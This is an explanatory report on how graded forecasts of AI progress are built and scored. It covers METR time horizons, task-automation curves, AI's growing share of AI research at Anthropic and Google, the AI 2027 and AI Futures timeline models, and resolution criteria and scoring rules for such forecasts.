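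The range matters more than the median. The simulation gave a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. The range is this wide mostly because nobody knows the distance. Davidson also warned that the model ignores deployment delays and assumes that data is not a constraint.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds a similar curve into a model of the world economy. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at f₀ and begins to rise when effective compute C passes a threshold C₀. It reaches 100% at C₁. Between the two:

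f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(C₁ / C₀)

If C₁ is 10,000 times C₀ and AI starts with 4% of tasks, each tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 24% of tasks. Besides being able to do a task, AI needs computing power to perform it. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount one worker needs.

The model then turns work into economic output, Y:

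Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ, where W = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ) and ρ < 0

A is the level of technology, K is capital and F is a fixed resource such as land. The exponents α and μ set how much output depends on capital and on the fixed resource. W combines all the tasks, and Tᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. W is a generalised mean with a negative exponent, so, as with the minimum, the scarcest tasks limit the total.

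In a simplified case, ρ is −1 and AI labour is unlimited on every task it can do. People's work on the remaining tasks is then the only limit on W. *GATE* allows two extremes, in which people displaced by AI either move freely to the remaining tasks or cannot move at all.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in W if people can move | Rise in W if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
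| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Output would rise by less than W unless capital and resources kept pace. Still, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies W by as much as going from zero to 90%. The results depend heavily on how well tasks can substitute for one another, how freely people move, and above all how long the last few tasks remain unautomated. Forecasts are also weakest for those tasks.

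Neither model can show whether AI will ever automate every task. *GATE* assumes that enough computing power will automate everything, and full automation remains the true outcome even under its option for uncertainty. It also places tasks in a fixed order of difficulty and allows no new ones to appear. These assumptions make the model manageable, but they exclude most of the ways a real automation curve could flatten out below 100%.

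### AI researchers' forecasts

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. They asked separately about individual tasks, all tasks and all occupations. For most of the 39 individual milestones, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance within ten years. It gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

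Automation curves can explain the first gap. Even if most tasks are automated within ten years, the hardest will take longer, and "every task" includes many that were not among the 39.

The researchers' forecasts put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should come no later, because machines that can do every task can do every task in every occupation. Perhaps "occupations" made the researchers think of trust, law and physical presence, while "tasks" made them think of benchmarks. Either way, they did not have one stable forecast that both questions measured. Their answers also changed a great deal in a year. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

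Forecasters can build an automation curve by asking experts about one concrete task at a time. Such questions leave less room for interpretation, but the resulting curve is little help in predicting when every task on the list will be automated.

### Professional tasks and whole projects

Tests on real work can replace some of these guesses. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

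The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent succeeded on a project only if evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

The two tests appeared about a month apart, so better models cannot explain the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%. Each GDPval task is one well-specified piece of work, with instructions and reference files supplied. The freelance projects are longer, often combine several kinds of file, and may fail because of a single broken part. They also include much more visual work, which AI did poorly at the time. Neither score describes the models of late 2026, but the difference shows how much an automation curve depends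 on how its author divides work into tasks.

Like Epoch AI's scores, a win rate does not measure the share of tasks that are automated. A model that wins half the comparisons might do half of the tasks reliably, or it might do every task well half the time, in which case a person would have to check all of its work.

### AI's share of AI research

AI companies now publish curves for their own research. Anthropic's index uses the 0-to-5 automation levels that Epoch AI's Ho proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 R&D tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

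The result for August depends on which level counts as automated:

| Standard | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates | More than 90% |
| AI leads | 26% |
| AI works fully autonomously | 0% |

In February, the share that Claude led was under 1%. The rapid rise partly reflects the threshold, since many tasks may have been just short of "leads" and crossed it at about the same time. Claude also judged its own role, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans for embedded outside evaluators to monitor these numbers.

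*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd, who extrapolated the data and expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, very different curves can fit two data points. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028, while a logistic (S-shaped) curve reaches 92% as early as February 2027. Both projections are for work that AI leads under human supervision. The August figure for fully autonomous work was zero, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

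Google's figures show a similar gap between doing the work and directing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The remaining 12% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google counted code changes, which can be tiny, while Anthropic looked at the whole range of research tasks and allowed supervision.

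Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at directing research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research involves long chains of these decisions, so 64% is well short of what a researcher working alone would need.

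The share of work automated is also a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI's contribution was larger, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The extra speed could come from the much larger share of work on which AI collaborates. But the estimate of the overall pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so 1.35 may also be about right.

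Controlled experiments would normally settle such a question, but they are becoming harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that in a follow-up trial of AI's effect on software developers, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. The trial therefore probably underestimated the effect. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time taken on one task was no longer a useful measure. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking other indicators, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of salaries.

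### Jobs are more than lists of tasks

All these curves assume that a job is the sum of its tasks. One objection is that the task lists are incomplete. Most studies of the US economy use O\*NET, a government database of the tasks in each occupation. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports on Stanford research that found 79 missing tasks by interviewing workers in six occupations. The interviews were also incomplete, matching only 75% of the tasks already in O\*NET. If a curve reaches 90% on listed tasks that make up four-fifths of a job, and AI can do none of the rest, then AI can do 72% of the job.

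Jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Anthropic compared what would be left of two occupations without the tasks it saw Claude performing. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Automating the same share of tasks could therefore lower the skill required in one job and raise it in another.

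AI also creates work. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. A curve based on last year's tasks omits these new ones, even though people may spend much of their time supervising them or using the results. If new tasks keep appearing, AI can automate every task on the original list without ending the need for people.

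Deciding what to do, passing work between colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes are also tasks, as defenders of task lists can point out, and a forecaster should include them. But they are hard to test separately because they consist of managing the job's other tasks. In one small example, Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI. According to Hong and colleagues, AI failed every task he tried, though he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Success on those tasks would be a big step, but it would not show whether AI could do his job for a year.

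Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This test needs no task list, because the slowdown would reflect missing tasks, new tasks and coordination. No company is likely to run that experiment, so someone would have to estimate the slowdown, and Cotra acknowledges that the 25% threshold is arbitrary. The test is still a better target for forecasts of full automation than 100% of a task list. The automation curve is more useful before full automation, when a company or government needs to know which work AI will take over next.

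## How a graded forecast is built

Forecasters build a graded forecast in five steps, whichever scale they use. The time horizon is the simplest example because METR publishes both a current value and a growth rate.

1. Choose the scale, here METR's 50% time horizon.
2. Fix the present value, which Kinniment and colleagues put at up to 27 hours in November 2026.
3. Choose a growth law. The simplest is a constant doubling time.
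4. Put a range on each of these numbers.
5. Read off either the level that AI will reach by a given date or the date when it will reach a given level.

### From 27 hours to a work-year

With a constant doubling time T and a present horizon h₀, the wait for a horizon H is:

months needed = T × log₂(H / h₀)

A time horizon of 27 hours must double 2.6 times to reach a work-month, or about 167 hours. That would take 9.5 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, which puts it around September 2027. It would take 18 months at the seven-month doubling time METR measured in 2025. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours requires 6.2 doublings, which would take 22 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one.

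The same line also gives the expected horizon on a given date. At the end of 2027, the horizon would be about 360 hours at the faster rate and 100 hours at the slower one.

These figures are for METR's tasks. If real work is 30 times harder, a little less than the gaps Naam calculated, today's 27-hour horizon corresponds to 54 minutes of real work. Reaching a given horizon would then take 4.9 more doublings, which adds about 18 months at the faster rate and 34 at the slower one.

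| Doubling time | Is real work harder? | Work-month horizon | Work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | No | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | No | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 3.6 months | 30 times | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| 7 months | 30 times | April 2031 | May 2033 |

A forecaster who thinks the four rows are equally likely would assign a 50% chance to reaching a work-month horizon by the end of 2028 and a 25% chance to reaching a work-year horizon by then. In practice, forecasters usually draw thousands of combinations of assumptions from continuous ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, but they turn those assumptions into probabilities in the same way.

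The right correction depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would delay the forecast dates by four to six months at the faster rate. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates horizons around 20 times longer than METR's, which would bring the dates forward by 16 months. Its author had expected them to be about four times longer.

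If the gap between METR's tasks and real work doubled every year, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months on those tasks would double every 5.1 months in real work.

### Faster or slower than exponential

The doubling time may also change as horizons grow. The table shows the wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. All three rows start with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

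| Each doubling takes | Work-month | Work-year | Work-year, if real work is 30 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 9 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 10% more time | 10 months | 29 months | 68 months |

The choice of growth law has little effect on a forecast of the next few doublings, but it affects a forecast for a target 11 doublings away more than anything else does.

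One argument for faster growth is that skills generalise to longer tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent that year, guesses that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Somebody who can run a project for a week may need few new skills to run one for a year. This is plausible for people, but language models learn from examples, and complete records of year-long projects are much scarcer than tutorials for short tasks.

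*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a more theoretical argument. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, and an exponential curve cannot reach infinity in a finite time. This argument works for Ngo's t-AGI but is weaker for METR's horizon. People themselves reached only about 1.5 hours on METR's measure, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

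The strongest argument is that AI speeds up AI research. Suppose reaching some level would take two years at today's pace. It would take 15 months if the pace doubled every year, and less than a year if it doubled every six months.

The main argument for slower growth is that AI companies, which have been buying much more computing power each year, may run into limits on chips, energy, investment and staff. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If time horizons depend on computing power, they would grow more slowly when growth in computing power slows.

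Gains from reinforcement learning may also run out. Companies began to scale it up rapidly around 2024, when the growth in horizons accelerated. They could increase it tenfold fairly cheaply while it used only a small part of their computing power, but they can't once it uses most of it. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

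The same analysis expected AI to double the speed of companies' research in early 2028, once horizons reached about six months. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling in autumn 2026, when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours. The feedback from AI to AI research may therefore begin at much shorter horizons than forecasters assumed, which favours faster growth. The discrepancy also suggests that horizons are a poor guide to when the feedback begins.

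### The curve in *AI 2027*

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This AI would be as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one and worked 30 times faster, and there were 30 copies of each.

The simpler of the model's two methods projected METR's 80% horizon forward from 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought it needed 10 years. Both gave about a 40% chance to a constant doubling time and about 40% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The model then shortened the projected time further to account for AI speeding up research.

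A computational physicist who went through the equations and code objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. On it, n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length, even a nanosecond.

The curve also makes the required horizon surprisingly unimportant. Before any allowance for faster research, the waits are:

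| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. Their dates are more than two years apart with a constant doubling time but only eight months apart on the superexponential curve, so the forecast depended largely on the choice of curve.

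The critic had several other objections:

- The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the simulations gave it no uncertainty.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated 3–30%.
- METR had only 11 data points. A different curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted them equally well, but put the horizon in 2030 at a few months instead of infinity.
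- A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend did not come from the model. Its authors had drawn it separately, with each doubling taking 15% less time.

The authors accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They also added uncertainty to the 10% figure. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. They first said the critique would not move their median date much, but later thought the resulting changes might.

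The critique seems right about the superexponential curve, since neither the data nor the theory singled it out. It is a much weaker argument against early dates, because with the same central settings and a constant doubling time, the method still gave September 2028, compared with January 2027 on that curve.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new one, the AI Futures Model, simulates the growth of computing power, research staff and AI's own contribution to research, and reports when AI reaches each of five stages:

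| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and replace all the company's researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
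| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The forecast for the first stage still relied on METR's trend. The forecasters chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach it. After that stage, the most important quantity is "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Coding matters less and less because computing power for experiments is limited, however many coders a company has.

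Once AI has replaced human researchers, its improvements may speed up further progress. An AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling was assumed to take about 30% less time than the last. That still happened to some degree in 38% of the new simulations, where successive doublings took less time.

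With Lifland's central settings, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
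| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit | About 1 year |

Part of the largest change corrected the old model's implicit assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, which meant that research running twice as fast would produce gains twice as fast forever. Most of the five-year shift came from the modellers reconsidering how AI progress works, which suggests that a forecast's range should allow for errors in the model as well as in its inputs. Lifland made this allowance by hand, moving his own median for the Automated Coder to mid-2032 from the model's late 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

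The forecast still depended heavily on the growth law. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted the Automated Coder in 2029, but in 2034 if horizons grew exponentially. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the prediction was 2030 even under exponential growth.

By August 2026, the group had turned to other scales, because nobody could say which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Present uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the required level is much easier to choose. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that an Automated Coder would require 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would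 arrive around May 2028.

### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa simplified further in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. The AI Futures Model of the time had 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing the one that controls superexponential growth could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

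It consists of two equations:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E))

- S is the efficiency of AI software, and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate.
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help.
- β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find.
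- E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks.
- v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for horizons.

The term L / (1 − f) represents the effect of automation. Researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, so at 99% automation those tasks get 100 times as much human labour.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could automate 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026. He also assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. With the middle of Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute. If growth stayed constant at that rate, this would take 5.7 years, until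 about September 2031. Kwa's full simulation has a median in 2032, presumably because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software gains become harder to find.

Kwa assumed that time horizons do not grow superexponentially, that AI approaches 100% automation without ever reaching it, and that progress on one task cannot make up for a lack of progress on another. All three assumptions delay the forecast date, yet most simulations still gave 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

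That conclusion may be too strong, because the models share many assumptions and Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses. He also could not test the model on earlier years, since AI did little of the research before 2025. But the two most influential parameters, β and v, are easy to identify, which makes the model easier to critique than one with 33 parameters.

### The November 2026 update

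The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply on November 10, 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lorica reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

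Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which even their most aggressive earlier forecast had considered very unlikely. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They reached this view by comparing several methods:

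| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports for its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
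| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gave a later date when the forecasters also required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because simulations that only had to match the November figure of 1.7 typically grew faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

A speed-up of 1.7 is large by Kwa's equations. Automating a fraction f of research tasks multiplies the rate of software progress by (1 / (1 − f))^α, and α is at most 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. A speed-up of 1.7 would therefore require AI to automate at least 78% of research tasks, or 92% with α in the middle of its range. On the rough calculation above, AI would not reach even 78% until about the end of 2027. Either automation is at least a year ahead of Kwa's central assumptions, extra labour helps more than he assumed, or METR's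 estimate is too high.

The estimate could well be too high. Lorica notes that the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Several of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The filtered simulations deserve particular caution because, when an observation falls in the least likely 4% of a model's simulations, the few that match it may be right, but the model may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion.

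Other forecasters moved towards earlier dates, though not all as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This calculation assumes one growth law, and a few months of data cannot show whether it will hold. Mowshowitz's view seems the most reasonable of these, since the new evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility but comes largely from one company.

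All these models track continuous quantities but end in dates for named stages, partly because the limits on progress change from stage to stage. Coding is an important limit before the Automated Coder, while research taste and computing power matter more afterwards, so the modellers need to know when the change happens. People also need to choose a point on the scale at which to act. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, will not begin at a single moment, but still finds it useful to name the point when it is clearly under way.

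A graded model predicts progress in the months before its forecast date, as well as the date itself. The AI Futures Model forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2029 and also predicted how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026. Checking the earlier prediction revealed a problem two years before the forecast date, when a forecast of the date alone could not yet have failed.

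## How graded forecasts are resolved and scored

The AI Futures Project could check its prediction for November 2026 because METR had just estimated roughly the same quantity. Forecasters cannot count on having such an estimate, so they write in advance a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether a forecast came true.

### What the rule has to fix

"Will the best AI's time horizon pass 32 hours by the end of 2026?" sounds precise, but it leaves five things open:

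1. The measure. A horizon of 27 hours at 50% success may be only about five hours at 80%.
2. The version. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1. Whether any model released by the end of August 2025 had passed three hours therefore depends on the suite. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, so many others have only an old figure.
3. The measurer. By Naam's calculation, METR-style horizons are dozens of times longer than those inside OpenAI and Google.
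4. The date. It could be the day a company releases a model, the day somebody tests it or the day the result appears. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they dated from September 23.
5. What happens if measurement stops. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, which is no help in deciding whether a horizon passed a particular number of hours.

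"Best AI" in the question also means, in practice, the best model that METR has measured. METR does not promise to test every notable model, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon.

### Applying the checklist to each scale

Forecasts on Google DeepMind's level matrix can't be resolved as written, because there is no agreed benchmark for determining which level a system has reached. A forecaster could ask a panel to vote, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its AGI question, but the forecast would then be partly about what the panel members think "most tasks" means.

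The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has a list of abilities and a formula, but the result depends on the weights and the grader. Suppose a model gets full marks in nine domains and 4 out of 10 in long-term memory storage. With equal weights it scores 94%, just short of the 95% in Khoja's forecast for the end of 2028. If memory storage counted for 8% instead of 10%, the same model would score 95.2% and the forecast would come true. A more generous grader could have the same effect. Resolving the forecast also requires someone to keep publishing scores.

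Time horizons are easier to resolve, but only while METR maintains a suite that is hard enough. TH1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so a 32-hour horizon on that suite would have been an extrapolation. METR also says in the note that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

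A few tasks near the threshold can also decide how a forecast resolves. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that covered the best models' horizons in 2025. A company could change a forecast's resolution by training its model on similar tasks, without making the model much better at anything else.

Revising the starting point can also affect forecasts of growth rates. Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money, had a market on the doubling time during 2026. A trader pointed out that TH1.1 had raised the figures for late 2025, which would make growth in 2026 look slower. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, rose from 289 to 320 minutes. If the horizon then doubled every three months for a year, it would reach 85 hours from the new figure, compared with 77 from the old one.

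The main problem with resolving an automation curve is the list of tasks. Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 listed tasks this year and 70 next year, but people also take on 25 new tasks that AI cannot do. The share of tasks AI can do rises from 60% to 70% on the original list but falls to 56% on the updated one. A frozen list is better for resolving a forecast, even though it gradually becomes a worse description of the work.

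The standard for "automated" matters just as much, as the three very different figures for Anthropic's research in August show. Because Anthropic also chooses the tasks and the grader, a forecast about its index is partly a forecast of those choices.

### The METR staff poll

In late 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, as a comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* relays. Subtraction gives these probabilities:

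| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 hours | 32% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 39% |
| Over 32 hours | 29% |

Only twelve people answered the poll's 16-hour question and ten answered the 32-hour one, so the 39% is the difference between the averages of two slightly different groups. About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

The longest published horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes. It had to double at least about every five months to pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and at least every four months to pass 32 hours. At METR's original seven-month pace, it would have reached about 10 hours by then.

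Both answers were conditional on METR reporting "something analogous to today's time horizon metric". The employee who ran the poll explained that METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and might not find a way to extend the suite. On average, respondents gave the question about a 60% chance of resolving.

This condition makes the forecast harder to interpret, because measurement was most likely to fail if AI improved very quickly. For illustration, suppose the staff's beliefs had been as follows:

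| Horizon | Chance of this horizon | Chance METR could measure it | Chance of both | Share of the measurable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 hours | 24% | 80% | 19% | 32% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 36% | 65% | 23% | 39% |
| Over 32 hours | 40% | 44% | 18% | 29% |

The last column matches the poll, and the chances of both add up to 60%. But in this example the staff think there is a 40% chance of a horizon over 32 hours, not 29%. Quoting the 29% without the condition could understate how much progress METR's staff expected.

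### Whether a TH2 figure counts

METR extended its suite. If Kinniment and colleagues' 27-hour estimate on TH2 counts and no higher estimate appears, the outcome is in the middle bin.

One could argue against counting it because the tasks are new and much longer, most of their human completion times are estimates, and nobody in 2025 could have known how a TH2 hour would compare with a TH1 hour.

But the figure probably counts. It comes from the same organisation, uses human completion times and a 50% success rate, and covers tasks with checkable answers. Estimated times were not new, since TH1.1 also relied on them for most of its longest tasks. Most importantly, the poll included the condition because METR might fail to build a harder suite, so it would be odd to void the forecast because METR built one.

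Manifold's August market had a more explicit clause, which allowed it to resolve as "N/A" if METR stopped publishing a headline result and its later evaluations used benchmarks too different to compare with the mid-2025 estimates. Read literally, the clause required both conditions, so a new benchmark suite with a headline figure would not trigger it. Even if both were met, resolving as "N/A" was a matter of judgement, because the clause used the word "may".

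A 27-hour horizon would stay in the middle bin after either of two possible corrections, but both together would move it to the bottom bin. If the move to TH2 had inflated horizons by 55%, as the move to TH1.1 did for GPT-5, 27 hours would correspond to about 17 hours on the earlier suite, just above the middle bin's lower limit of 16. A 35% reduction from using a different curve would leave nearly 18 hours. The two corrections combined would give about 11 hours. ErnestScribbler considers a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a range that spans all three bins.

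These errors affect what we can learn about AI from the forecast, but not how it resolves, because the poll was about the figure METR reports. As of early December 2026 that figure is 27 hours, and at METR's latest doubling time it would reach 32 hours in about four weeks. METR's evaluations usually take at least a week or two, so a model released in December might get its score in January. The poll did not specify whether the release date or the score date would count.

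A better clause would have specified METR's latest headline suite, a publication deadline and how to handle a partial result. For example, if METR could report only that a horizon was above 16 hours, the 16-hour question could resolve while the 32-hour question stayed open.

### Giving credit for being close

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare their curve with a METR-style one.

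The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so they do better by reporting what they believe. If the score were the distance between p and o, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and they would do better by exaggerating.

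The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered bins:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²

For k bins, F₁ is the forecast probability of the lowest bin, F₂ is the probability of the lowest two together, and so on. Each O is 1 if the outcome fell in the corresponding group of bins and 0 otherwise.

For the METR poll, F₁ is 0.32 and F₂ is 0.32 + 0.39, or 0.71. If the horizon ends the year in the middle bin, the score is:

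(0.32 − 0)² + (0.71 − 1)² = 0.102 + 0.084 = 0.19

If it ends in the top bin, the score is:

(0.32 − 0)² + (0.71 − 0)² = 0.102 + 0.504 = 0.61

With three bins, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Some people divide by the number of thresholds, which would give 0.09 and 0.30. The two terms are the Brier scores for the poll's two questions, whether the horizon would pass 16 hours and whether it would pass 32 hours.

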